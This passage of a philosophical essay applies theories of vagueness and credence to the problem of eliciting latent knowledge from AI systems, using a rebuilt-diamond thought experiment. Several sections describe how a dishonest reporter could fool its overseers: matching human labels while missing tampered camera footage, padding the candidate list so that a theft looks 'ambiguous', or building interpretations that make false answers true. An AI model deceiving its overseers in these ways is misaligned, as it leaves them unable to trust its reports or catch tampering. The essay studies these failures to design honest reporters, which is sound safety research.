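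The reply works better for a single ticket than for the pair. If one person holds both tickets, the bookmaker owes her 100 even though nobody can say which ticket won, and that is enough for the Dutch book to work. Field's defenders could insist that a ticket pays only if it *determinately* wins. Then neither ticket pays, so the pair is also worth 0, which equals the sum of the two ticket prices. But Field's number now looks like an ordinary credence in "it is determinately the same diamond" rather than an unusual credence in "it is the same diamond".

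Epistemicists can't settle the bet either, because on their view one ticket has won but nobody can find out which. The price of 50 assumes that someone who knows the hidden referent will pay out. If a court will decide who gets the money, both sides should price the tickets by predicting the court's ruling. A 70% chance that it will rule for "same" makes that ticket worth 70 on either view.

### Ambivalence instead of uncertainty

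Schiffer thinks that both sides rely on one kind of partial belief where two are needed. In *The Things We Mean* (2003), he distinguishes standard partial belief, the kind of uncertainty we have about an unseen coin, from vagueness-related partial belief, a kind of ambivalence in which a person feels pulled towards both answers without thinking that one of them is determinately right. He starts from the observation that vagueness characteristically comes with some kind of partial belief. Wright considers this observation solid in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (2006).

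The two kinds of belief follow different rules. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* shows this with a pair of coins. If both are fair, we should have a credence of 0.5 that the first will land heads, 0.5 that the second will land tails, and 0.25 that both will happen. Now suppose the first coin is a borderline case of "shiny", the second is a borderline case of "old", and we half-believe each description. It does not seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny *and* the second is old. Schiffer's rule gives this conjunction 0.5, the lower of the degrees of belief in its two parts. Ordinary probability gives it 0.25 if the two questions are independent, and Field's rule gives it 0.

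Schiffer needs four numbers to describe the owner who doesn't know what happened to her diamond. The owner has a standard belief of 0.3 in "same" and 0.2 in "different". If she knew the machine had rebuilt the stone, she would be ambivalent to degree 0.5 about each answer. There is a 0.5 chance that it did, so her vagueness-related belief in each answer is 0.25. The four numbers add up to 1, as Schiffer requires. The standard beliefs match Field's credences, and adding the two kinds of belief in each answer gives 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the even split.

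Schiffer's rules for combining sentences work less well. Under them, an owner who half-believes that the rebuilt stone is the same diamond and half-believes that it is not must also half-believe that it both is and is not. He accepts results like this for vague terms, but that combined claim is false whichever candidate the term refers to, so it is hard to see why the owner should believe it at all.

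MacFarlane adapts a similar case from Keefe. Tek is taller than Tim, and both are borderline tall. If we believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is, Schiffer's rules give "Tim is tall and Tek is not" the same degree, 0.4, as "both are tall". The rules don't account for the penumbral connection between the two claims, which is that if Tim is tall, Tek is too. MacFarlane also finds a case in which the four numbers for a conjunction add up to 0.97 instead of 1. He still finds the distinction between the two kinds of belief compelling, and it might survive with better rules.

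### Investing in someone who may be you

Credences matter most when a person has to act and the best action depends on which candidate is the referent. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, discusses such a case, which closely resembles the rebuilt diamond. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen calls the Cabinet, and a man called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. A broker offers Alpha an investment that will make Omega rich, but Alpha would have to use the money he needs for a final party. Alpha cares only about himself. Williams scores the outcomes as follows.

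| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject the offer | 10 | −90 |

Suppose first that nothing is indeterminate and the Cabinet has a 50% chance of killing Alpha and producing someone else. Investing then has an average score of 0 and rejecting has an average score of −40, so Alpha should invest. An epistemicist with even credences can give the same advice about the indeterminate case. Field offers no rule for decisions, and the usual calculation cannot rank the options with his credences because it multiplies every score by 0.

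Williams instead gives Alpha a separate credence for each precisification. On one, Alpha's credence that he is Omega is 1, and on the other it is 0. He does not average the two. Under a rule that Weatherson calls Caprice, Alpha may take any action that is best on at least one precisification, so he may invest or reject. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, with chances that match the proportion of precisifications favouring each action. With two equally weighted candidates, he is equally likely to invest or reject.

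Choosing at random is different from letting a coin decide. If the broker added a 1-point bonus for tossing a coin, the toss would score an average of 56 if Alpha is Omega and −94 if he is not. Investing scores higher than the toss if Alpha is Omega, and rejecting scores higher if he is not, so the toss is never the best option and Williams's rules forbid it.

They forbid other compromises for the same reason. Suppose a patient is on the border between life and death. An expensive, excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment is best in neither case, so a doctor who follows Williams won't choose it, though that choice might be sensible if the doctor were merely unsure whether the patient was alive.

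The diamond tickets show how costly this can be. Suppose each ticket costs 40. Buying both guarantees a profit of 20, so an owner with even credences should buy both. On each precisification, however, the best choice is to buy only the winning ticket, for a profit of 60. Under Williams's rules, she should therefore pick one ticket at random and refuse the other. She then gives up the certain profit of 20, and nothing settles whether she has made the 60 instead.

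Random choices can also lead to a guaranteed loss if Alpha makes each one separately. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. If he accepts, he can afford only a mediocre party, and he ends up with a score of 5 or −95. Either score is 5 points lower than he would have had if he had rejected the original offer.

Williams prevents this by making earlier choices constrain later ones, so that once Alpha has invested, he must go on acting as if he were Omega. This could be mere bookkeeping, but Williams is more attracted to the idea that Alpha has arbitrarily made up his mind and now believes that he is Omega. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William James similarly thought people could believe that a borderline case of survival was survival if the question was momentous and unavoidable.

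Schiffer told Williams that his own theory should not lead to such inconstant choices. In *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, Schiffer (2015) compares two judges who must rule on a case that the law leaves indeterminate. One thinks there is no correct answer, and the other thinks there is one that nobody can know. He argues that it would be irrational for the second judge to keep searching for that answer, and that both should instead consider which result is desirable and which rule would work well in future cases.

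The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt thinks the judges could still behave differently earlier, when they find a case hard but do not know whether the law settles it. The judge who believes every case has a correct answer may study it longer.

### Is the unsettled question worth caring about?

Andrew Bacon's *Vagueness and Thought* (2018) keeps ordinary probability for vague matters but limits what a rational person can care about. Bacon thinks vagueness belongs to thought first and to language only as a result. Spencer's *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (2022) presents one of Bacon's arguments. Suppose we think it equally likely that Harry has one hair and that he has 30,000, and then a reliable informant tells us he is bald. We now think one hair is more likely, but we have not ruled out 30,000. Precise information would either eliminate one of the possibilities or leave the balance between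 them unchanged, so what we have learned must be vague.

Bacon thinks a person can know every precise fact and still be uncertain about a vague one, so the owner can have a credence of 0.5 that the rebuilt stone is the same diamond. He also thinks rational people who fully grasp a concept and know all the precise facts must have the same credence. If two experts know all those facts but one has a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.6, at least one of them is irrational or confused. This standard is demanding because neither expert has missed a precise fact.

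Spencer also claims that it is irrational to care about a vague question for its own sake. In his example, a patient cares about the result of a cancer test only because she cares whether she has cancer, and once she knows, she should stop caring what the test showed. Similarly, the diamond's owner may want to know whether the stone has its original atoms, whether it ever ceased to exist as a solid object, and what a buyer would pay for it. Once she knows all the precise facts, she should not care whether it counts as "the same diamond".

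This removes Alpha's dilemma. In Williams's table, investing scores 100 in one column and −100 in the other, although the precise facts are the same in both. On Bacon's principle, the scores must be the same too, so unsettled reference alone cannot change which of two actions ranks higher. Alpha should choose according to how much he cares about the precise facts, such as which memories will survive. Williams, in arguing for his own approach, assumes that what matters is whether Alpha himself survives. So he and Bacon disagree more about what to value than about how to calculate.

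Spencer thinks Bacon's principle is plausible for some vague matters but not for all. If two possibilities match exactly in how painful everything is and differ only in how painful something must be to count as "pain", it would be bizarre to prefer one to the other. But Spencer argues that it can be rational to care about truth for its own sake even if truth is vague. If so, an owner who wants her beliefs to be true might still care about the answer after learning everything else about the stone.

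### What "50%" leaves out

Forecasters are well calibrated if about half of the claims to which they give a 50% chance turn out to be true, and similarly for other percentages. This test does not work for ties. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to 100 claims, 60 about coin tosses and 40 about exact ties. About 30 of the coin claims should turn out to be true, but nobody can score the 40 claims about ties, so even a good record cannot show whether 50% was the right credence for a tie.

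The number alone also may not distinguish the two kinds of claim. Williams invents a word, "hails", which is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". Before a fair coin lands, our credence that it will land hails is 0.5 on either precisification, the same as our credence that it will land heads. Once we see heads, we know whether the coin landed heads, but for an epistemicist with even credences, the probability of hails is still 0.5. On Williams's account, it is now 1 on one precisification and 0 on the other. A forecast of "50%" made before the toss therefore does not show whether looking at the coin will settle the question.

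A person or an AI model that reports a probability can avoid this problem by reporting the unsettled part separately. The owner who doesn't know what happened in the vault could say there is a 55% chance that the diamond is the same one. It would be more useful to say there is a 30% chance that it is the same in either sense, a 20% chance that it is different in either sense, and a 50% chance that the answer depends on what "same diamond" means. Her listener then knows that they might be able to find out from the security records which of the three is true, but that in the third case no record would settle whether the diamond is the same one.

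Field's two credences, 0.3 and 0.2, do not by themselves show why they add up to less than 1. As Field points out, imprecise evidence can also produce such numbers. Someone might be able to say only that the chance of rain is at least 30% and the chance of no rain is at least 20%. Those figures leave the same gap of 50%, but better evidence about the weather could close it. A forecaster therefore has to say in words how much of the doubt is about what happened and how much is about what the question means.

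## What could an honest AI reporter be asked to report?

The vault's owner could ask the reporter about the rebuilt diamond in several ways, some of which call for an answer that nobody could check. She needs a standard for deciding which answers are honest. Christiano and colleagues propose that a reporter fails if it gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer.

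They have no formal definition of "know" and leave the verdict to human judgement, but they list features that together make a failure hard to dispute. In such a failure, the question is about something in the world, and its meaning is clear both in the case at hand and in the training cases. The two answers are far apart, even allowing for vagueness in the terms. The AI understands how people use the words. Part of its computation tracks the thing in question, and the AI predicts better as a result.

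Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the footage looks normal, and the reporter says the diamond is still there. The reporter fails, because all the features of a failure are present. With the rebuilt diamond, the question has two possible meanings, and whether "yes" or "no" is right depends only on which meaning applies. On the indecision view, neither answer is determinately worse. According to epistemicism, one is worse, but the reporter can't know which. Dorr would say it is indeterminate which answer the reporter knows to be right, so there is no answer it *unambiguously* knows to be worse. On all three views, neither answer fails when compared with the other.

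But the standard compares an answer with every alternative, and the reporter may have a better answer than "yes" or "no". The owner learns much more from "A machine took it apart and put the same atoms back" than from either word. If she lets the reporter answer in full sentences, it can know that a bare "yes" is worse than this description, even though it can't know that "yes" is worse than "no".

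### Why ARC leaves ties out

Unsettled questions can make training favour the wrong reporter. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 questions in the training data are ties, and the people who labelled them picked "yes" or "no" out of habit. If training rewards the reporter for matching their answers exactly, an honest reporter can only guess at those 10 and will match about 995 answers in all. A reporter that predicts what people would say can learn their habits and match all 1,000, so training would favour it even though a tampered camera can fool it.

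Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising the answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse. This rule penalises neither reporter on the 10 ties. It removes one reason for training to favour the other reporter over the honest one, but it doesn't make training favour the honest one.

They also restrict the problem to what they call narrow elicitation, where the reporter has to answer only questions that already mean something to people, and only when the answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They think this may be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser, they can settle the hard questions later. And if the world is going well, people don't need to resolve borderline cases, because once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy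 or happy, "something has already gone wrong".

This is a good reason when the owner is choosing between plans, because she can reject any plan with an unclear outcome as long as another plan's outcome is clearly good. On the indecision view, she also loses no knowledge by postponing the question, since there is nothing to find out until people decide what to mean.

It is less convincing as a claim about good futures in general. When surgeons stop a patient's heart for an operation, the patient is arguably a borderline case of being alive, and nothing has gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues could reply that surgeons understand this case and can explain it in familiar terms. But then it matters whether people can understand how the situation came about, not whether it is borderline.

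### From "is it one?" to "why does it look like one?"

Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a lasting object. Someone asks it whether a chair is the one she was sitting on a minute ago. The researchers think the AI should say "yes", because people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair.

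Now suppose someone secretly replaces the chair with a lookalike between those times, either all at once or one tiny piece at a time. If it was replaced piece by piece, it may be ambiguous whether it is the same chair. But it clearly looks the same because someone chose the new parts to match, not because nothing has happened to it. The same applies to the ancient puzzle about the ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replaced all its planks. The reporter need not say whether it is the same ship, but it should be able to say why the ship still looks the same.

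In their strawberry example, an AI creates a strawberry on a plate from scratch, and nothing settles which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry. The owner can instead ask where the thing came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant. The AI might have made the plant too, so she has to keep asking until she reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the chain breaks before she reaches such a plant, the reporter can say that something happened that she has no concepts for. That answer is vague, but it rules out the ordinary history.

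A third example is "miasma", a term from the false theory that bad air causes disease. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, and its users ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would like it to say "yes" if flu spread among the guests, because something real produces the pattern that people call miasma. They would like it to say "no" if someone poisoned the guests one by one, because the pattern would then be a coincidence. They add that a wrong answer about miasma would not be a convincing failure, because the theory is too crude to support unambiguous claims.

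This is close to Lewis's idea that a name can refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting what people say. It also allows ties. "Miasma" could refer to germs in general or only to airborne germs, and both fit the rule about patterns equally well. If ten guests caught an infection from oysters, germs caused the outbreak but airborne germs did not, so whether miasma caused it depends on which of the two the word refers to. The guests could avoid the problem by asking what made them ill.

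The same change of question works for the rebuilt diamond, where the AI can be asked why the diamond looks the same. The answer "because it sat on its pedestal all day" is false and "because a machine put every atom back" is true, whichever candidate "same diamond" refers to.

However, asking about causes reveals only where the truth departs from an explanation people already have. If tiny machines in Bob's brain made him pick 7 when he tried to choose a number at random, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, since people have no better account of why anyone picks 7. If the machines made him answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the reporter would be wrong to say that he answered from memory, because people do explain such answers by memory and that explanation would no longer apply.

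### What counts as the normal reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later built a research programme on this kind of question. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and finding out why the predictor expects the cameras to show it. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. The next step is to check whether the same explanation applies in a new case. ARC does not yet have an adequate account of what an explanation is, so this is still only a plan.

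The plan handles even a perfect forgery. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica. The arrangement of atoms is the same before and after, but normally it stays the same because small disturbances are too weak to change it. Here someone designed a huge disturbance to leave it unchanged. The machine that rebuilds the diamond also causes a huge disturbance, so the plan should flag that case too. The Alignment Research Center suggests that we could define the diamond as not stolen if it appears on camera for the normal reason, but adds that the meaning of "stealing" is not what ultimately matters.

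The word "normal" can itself have several candidate referents. Imagine that a thief sends a swarm of microscopic robots to carry off the diamond, and the vault's AI destroys them with its own swarm, so the diamond drops back onto its pedestal. The cameras still show light from a stable arrangement of atoms, which is normal. But no training case involved a diamond that survived a battle between robots. Whether the diamond is there for the normal reason depends on how much detail the explanation includes.

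A false alarm in that case would do the owner little harm if she could look into it. False alarms would matter more if she often wanted unusual things to happen. When Paul Christiano (2022) posted the proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, a reader called Vaniver objected that the important cases typically involve wanting things done for unusual reasons, and gave a safe cure for cancer as an example. If an unprecedented drug cures a patient, she has not recovered for the normal reason, but she has recovered in the way she hoped.

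Researchers have begun testing simpler versions of the idea on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes looking for a signal that something unusual is happening inside a model, without trying to understand all of its reasoning. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, such detectors worked well on some tasks but not all. An alarm of this kind gives the owner a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't show whether she still has her diamond.

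### Does a safe reporter need a true boundary?

An owner who wants to avoid unclear outcomes needs a reporter that can recognise them. Some alignment researchers doubt that training on clear cases could guarantee this. They start with two requirements. The reporter must be safe, meaning it never says "yes" when the true answer is "no". (It may say "no" when the true answer is "yes", since that only rules out a good plan.) It must also be useful, meaning it correctly says "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't have judged for themselves.

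Suppose a training method always met both requirements, whichever cases it started with. Say the true answer is "yes" in 1,000 cases, and people can recognise 100 of them. The method produces a reporter that correctly identifies a 101st. People add that case to the training data and run the method again to get a 102nd. After at most 900 rounds, they have found all 1,000, including cases so strange that people would have to rethink their concepts before they could answer.

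How people rethink a concept depends on what they want it for. The organisers of a paragliding event might sort pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and find that only the licensed ones are experienced. Then an experienced foreign pilot arrives without a local licence. How the organisers should classify her depends on whether they care more about the law or about skill. The doubters argue that a few examples about diamonds contain no information about what people value, so no method could reliably extend "diamond" to every case. Even a method that stopped extending the term at the right place would need information about when people would want to revise the concept. The doubters have not proved this formally.

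Running the method many times is less powerful than it looks, because later rounds cannot extract more information than the original data and the method's other sources contain. The chance of a mistake also grows with each round. If each round independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 900 are right is only about 41%.

A more important reply is that the argument assumes that every case has a true "yes" or "no" answer. If the reporter can also answer "ambiguous", people can leave the case of the rebuilt diamond unresolved. The method then stops adding new cases at the edge of the clear ones, and it never has to guess how people would extend the word. There may still be many clear cases that people cannot judge for themselves, such as a theft hidden by perfectly forged footage, and ELK is mainly about those cases.

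This reply requires a more careful safety rule. For philosophers who identify truth with supertruth, the question about the rebuilt diamond has no true answer. The true answer is therefore not "no", so a reporter that said "yes" would obey the rule. On supervaluationism without gaps, whether the reporter had obeyed would be unsettled, and on epistemicism it would be a hidden fact. A better rule is that the reporter may say "yes" only if "yes" is right on every candidate referent. Supporters of all three views can apply that rule without first agreeing on whether the boundary exists.

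### The mirror-imaged dog

The reporter can say "ambiguous" only if it notices that a term's possible meanings now lead to different answers. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works perfectly. But many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the dog now has the wrong form to live on any food on Earth, so it will starve. Its owner, who has never heard of any of this, asks, "Is the dog healthy?"

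Until then, any dog with a sound body could live on ordinary food, so nobody had to say whether "healthy" required both. The owner doesn't know that a dog can now have a sound body and still be unable to live on ordinary food, and would never think to ask about its diet. Even after the dog died, an examination would show normal organs.

This may not be a tie. Someone who knew the facts might say at once that a dog nobody can feed is not healthy. The question would then fall within narrow elicitation, which is limited to what would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation, even if the questioner doesn't. Saying "yes" would then be a clear failure. If informed people would disagree about whether the dog is "healthy", "ambiguous" would be accurate but of little use to an owner who didn't know why. In both cases, she needs to hear that the dog can't live on any available food.

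The reporter has to know something about what people want from dogs and from diamonds, because geometry alone does not determine which changes matter. Carrying the dog into the next room puts its atoms where they have never been before, and that is harmless. A mirror-imaged diamond would be just as good as the original to nearly anyone who wanted a diamond. A reporter cautious enough to treat every unfamiliar change as ambiguous would report both of these as ambiguous.

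The example therefore supports the doubters' claim that extending a word safely requires some knowledge of human purposes, but it does not show that the reporter would lack that knowledge. An AI that has learned from human writing has plenty of evidence that people want their dogs to be able to eat, even if the reporter's training data included no question about it. Christiano and colleagues also expect a powerful AI to be able to reason at a basic level about what people want. The harder problem is getting the reporter to use this knowledge when the owner hasn't asked about food.

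### Truth is cheap if any interpretation will do

The difficulty so far has been about unusual cases, but a more general argument concerns what it means for the reporter's answers to be true. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Training the reporter to find a mapping that makes its answers true would not be enough, because far too many mappings would do that.

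Suppose one number in the predictor's calculations, *a*, is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise. Another, *b*, is 1 when the footage shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. In the training cases, nobody tampers with the camera.

| Case | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond stays | 1 | 1 |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | 0 | 0 |
| Later: a thief takes it and fakes the footage | 0 | 1 |

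A reporter that interprets "the diamond is in the vault" as "*b* is 1" gives the right answer in every training case. In the last case it answers "yes", which is true under that interpretation.

A more elaborate reporter could first predict what a person would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. Such an interpretation will usually exist, because Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true on some interpretation, and the predictor may have enough parts for the reporter to build many different interpretations from them. Putnam's argument applies here, with the predictor's calculations in place of the world. Requiring only that sentences be true on some interpretation does not make a reporter honest, just as it did not stop "London" from referring to Sydney.

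However, the footage is not a second candidate referent for "the diamond is in the vault". People who discover a fake say they were wrong to think the diamond was there, not that it was there until they stopped trusting the camera. Their usage therefore favours *a* over *b*, even though the training data do not. More data or better training could in principle fix the mistake about the footage, but they could not settle what the term refers to in the rebuilt diamond's case, because even the full range of human usage fits both candidates there.

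Preferring the simplest reporter, as Lewis's appeal to naturalness might suggest, could lead us to pick a dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a world made of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. Its inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each large block. They talk about objects, and each kind of object is really an exact pattern of cells. An honest reporter has to store every pattern in full, and the patterns could be enormous, whereas a reporter that predicts what the inhabitants would say needs only their rough theory of how objects behave, which may be much shorter.

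This is not an objection to reference magnetism itself, because reference magnetists measure how natural a *referent* is, while the training method would measure how complicated a *program* is. The words for objects could refer to the patterns of cells even if the shortest program that gave the right answers in training made no use of those patterns. Another suggestion is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study what the parts of a neural network do, and to track how each part acquired its role. Tracking this history would resemble the causal theory of reference, on which a name's history helps determine what it refers to.

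### Five requests about the rebuilt diamond

Suppose the owner has a reporter that translates properly and knows exactly what the machine did. The table gives its honest replies to five questions she might ask.

| Request | Indecision view | Epistemicism |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same diamond, yes or no? | "Nothing settles that" | "I don't know" |
| Is "yes" right on every candidate? | "No" | "No" |
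| What is the answer on each candidate? | "No" for unbroken existence, "yes" for same atoms | "No" for unbroken existence, "yes" for same atoms |
| Which candidate do we mean? | "Nothing settles that" | "One of them, but I don't know which" |
| How probable is it that it is the same? | depends on the theory of credence | "50%" |

If the owner insists on "yes" or "no", the views differ on what the reporter does wrong by picking one. For an epistemicist, it is guessing and might be right. If truth is supertruth, it says something that isn't true. On Dorr's view, its answer contradicts what it knows on one precisification but not on the other, so it is indeterminate whether it has lied. Williams might allow it to make up its mind arbitrarily, as Alpha may do about the Cabinet, but that choice belongs to the owner. On any of these views, the reporter could say "I can't give you a plain yes or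 no" and then describe what happened.

Asking whether "yes" is right on every candidate works well for safety. The answer for the rebuilt diamond is "no", so the owner can reject the plan without deciding what she means. She has to remember that this "no" doesn't mean the diamond is gone, because answering "no" to the original question isn't right on every candidate either.

Christiano and colleagues make a practical suggestion that comes close to this request, which is to train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. If some reporters took "same diamond" to mean unbroken existence and others took it to mean the same atoms, accepting "yes" only when all of them said it would check both candidates. But nothing ensures that each candidate has a reporter, and reporters might disagree only because some are faulty. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for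 the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried combining several models, among other ways of getting answers that people cannot check, and no technique reliably handled all three of their challenges.

The owner learns most by asking about each candidate referent separately. She can ask "Did it exist without interruption?" and "Does it have the same atoms in the same arrangement?" without mentioning "same diamond." Each question has a clear answer, so the replies are the same on both views. They also fit ARC's standard, because a reporter that swapped them would unambiguously know that it was giving worse answers.

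The views differ most when she asks which candidate she means. If the candidates are only nearly tied, epistemicism allows that a superior mind could work out the answer, and ARC expects the AI to understand everything relevant about how people use language. A reporter that had worked out that "same diamond" refers to unbroken existence but said "I don't know" would be hiding something. On the indecision view, if the standards themselves leave the matter open, the reporter would have no answer to hide, and it would be making one up if it named a candidate.

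People don't already know any hidden referents they could use as training examples, so training could not reward a reporter for identifying them correctly. If a reporter confidently named a candidate, its owner could not tell whether it had discovered the referent or had learned that people like confident answers. She would do better to ignore its choice and look at what it reports about each candidate.

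A request for a probability has a similar weakness. Christiano and colleagues note that even with ordinary uncertainty, one forecast is rarely unambiguously worse than another. A forecast that the diamond had a 10% chance of staying in the vault might have been reasonable even if the diamond stayed. When several referents fit equally well, even a long record of forecasts doesn't help, so the owner should ask only for the probability of each thing that might have happened.

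### Could "it is indeterminate" hide something?

A dishonest reporter could abuse the option of saying "ambiguous". After a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, it might say, "That depends on what you mean by 'same diamond'." It could defend this answer by adding a third candidate referent to the list.

| Candidate | A thief swaps it for a fake | A machine rebuilds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken existence | different | different |
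| Same atoms, same arrangement | different | same |
| Looks the same on camera | same | same |

With all three candidates on the list, the theft looks like an unsettled case. Without the third, the fake is a different diamond under every remaining candidate, and only the rebuilt diamond is unsettled. If unbroken existence were also removed, the rebuilt diamond would count as the same one under every candidate left. So a clear answer can look unsettled because the list includes a bad candidate, and leaving out a good candidate can hide the fact that an answer is unsettled.

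Which mistake is worse depends on what the owner is doing. If she is choosing a plan and accepts only those with a clear "yes", bad extra candidates will make her reject some good plans, while a missing candidate could make her approve a plan she would otherwise have rejected. If she is investigating a possible theft, an extra candidate can be just as harmful as a missing one, because she may stop looking when told the answer is ambiguous.

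She can reduce the danger by requiring a reporter that answers "indeterminate" to name the candidates and give the answer on each. If the list included "looks the same on camera", she would be suspicious and could cross that candidate out. The requirement also catches a reporter that uses a real tie to hide an ordinary fact. Someone who knows which of the two places called Princeton is a municipality can truthfully say that it is indeterminate whether Princeton is one, but he has to reveal what he knows when asked about each place separately.

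It is harder to say who should write the list. The owner can't do it alone, because she may not know that several referents fit her term equally well. Newton could not have listed proper mass and relativistic mass, and the dog's owner could not have listed two kinds of health. The AI is much more likely to notice, but she is still trying to establish whether it is honest.

Christiano and colleagues suggest training other AIs to point out how a person's judgement might be mistaken. Such a critic could say that a candidate is missing or that one doesn't fit how people talk. This would help if the critic's objections were easier to check than the original answer, as an objection to "looks the same on camera" would be. But they think a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a person uncertain in any situation. A critic with that ability could produce a plausible extra candidate for every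 question, and the owner would never get a clear answer.

The list of candidates can also be vague even if everyone involved is honest. Sometimes, as in a near tie, it is borderline whether a candidate fits usage well enough to be included. The reporter can then say that the candidate is doubtful and still give the answer that follows if the term refers to it. An epistemicist may think the list has an exact boundary and a supervaluationist may disagree, but both would want the owner to know if a doubtful candidate changed the answer.

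Before relying on any list, the owner can ask, without using the words "same diamond", whether the stone was ever in pieces, whether anyone carried it out of the vault, and whether the camera recorded what was in front of it. If the reporter answers "it depends what you mean" to all of these questions too, she has good reason to suspect the reporter rather than her own vocabulary.

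## Do people and language models treat unsettled questions as unknown ones?

A reporter that learns from human answers may also learn how people handle questions that nothing settles. Someone who thinks "tall" has a hidden boundary should treat whether a borderline man is tall as an unknown fact, like the result of a coin toss they haven't seen, while someone who thinks nobody ever settled the boundary should see no fact to guess. Several experiments have tried to find out which attitude people take.

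These experiments measure what speakers say and believe, which is only indirect evidence about what their words refer to. People could be wrong about whether a word has an exact boundary. The reference of "tall" depends partly on how people apply it to men, not on their opinions about whether it has an exact cut-off.

### Estimating where "tall" begins

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson (1999) argued that people do treat vagueness as ignorance. Their main experiments involved 652 students at Italian universities. They asked some students for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and others for the greatest height that makes it false. In one of these studies, the average answers were about 180 and 164 centimetres, a wide gap.

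Bonini and colleagues then asked about an exact boundary that the students didn't know, the average height of 30-year-old Italians, and found a similar gap. They concluded that people also think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary but are unsure where it is. They suggested that people would rather withhold a word than apply it wrongly, so they stay away from the boundary on both sides.

A supervaluationist would also expect the gap for "tall", if people call a man tall only when he is tall on every precisification. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach argue in *Vagueness, Logic and Use* (2011) that the wording of the questions may have produced the gap. The instructions asked for the smallest height, but the sentence students completed said only that a man is tall if he is at least so many centimetres. A student who put the boundary at 170 could truthfully write 180, since every man of 180 or more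 would be tall. Serchuk and colleagues repeated the study with Canadian students, giving some the original wording and asking others only for the smallest or greatest height.

| Students | Smallest height that is tall | Greatest height that is not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, original wording | 179.55 cm | 164.13 cm | 15.42 cm |
| Canadian, original wording | 182.49 cm | 177.30 cm | 5.19 cm |
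| Canadian, clearer wording | 166.88 cm | 173.53 cm | −6.65 cm |

With the clearer wording, the gap for "tall" reversed, as if some heights were both tall and not tall. The gaps for "old" and "long" disappeared. Serchuk and colleagues think nearly every theory of vagueness could explain any of these results, and they don't conclude that a man can be both tall and not tall. They also think the question is unfair because it presupposes that a smallest height exists. Some of their students left it blank or wrote that it was absurd.

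They also question the comparison with averages. People often call someone "average height" without having an exact figure in mind. If the Italian students understood the phrase that loosely, the similar gaps show only that they treated two vague expressions alike.

### "Tall and not tall"

In *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), Alxatib and Pelletier let people answer that they couldn't tell. They showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up, who appeared to be between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall. The students judged four statements about each man. They judged the man in the middle of the range, who appeared to be 5 feet 11 inches, as follows.

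| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Few students chose "can't tell", although an epistemicist thinks that is the right answer to the first two. One reviewer suggested that people avoid "can't tell" because it feels like giving up, and choose "false" instead, as the next most cautious answer. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that cautious people would then also reject "tall and not tall", which many of these students accepted.

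Most of those who accepted "tall and not tall" don't seem to have believed a contradiction. Of the 34 who called it true, only one also accepted both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" separately, and 11 rejected both. Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by supposing that "tall" has a strong reading, tall on every precisification, and a weak one, tall on at least one. Listeners normally choose the strong reading because it is more informative, so a borderline man is neither "tall" nor "not tall". But on that reading "tall and not tall" could not be true of anyone, so listeners use the weak one and take the sentence to mean that he is tall on some precisifications and not on others.

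If so, "tall and not tall" is a way of calling someone borderline, much like Dorr's "I do and I don't". An epistemicist can call the man borderline too, so the result doesn't count against a hidden boundary. But it does suggest that people can describe borderline cases without admitting ignorance.

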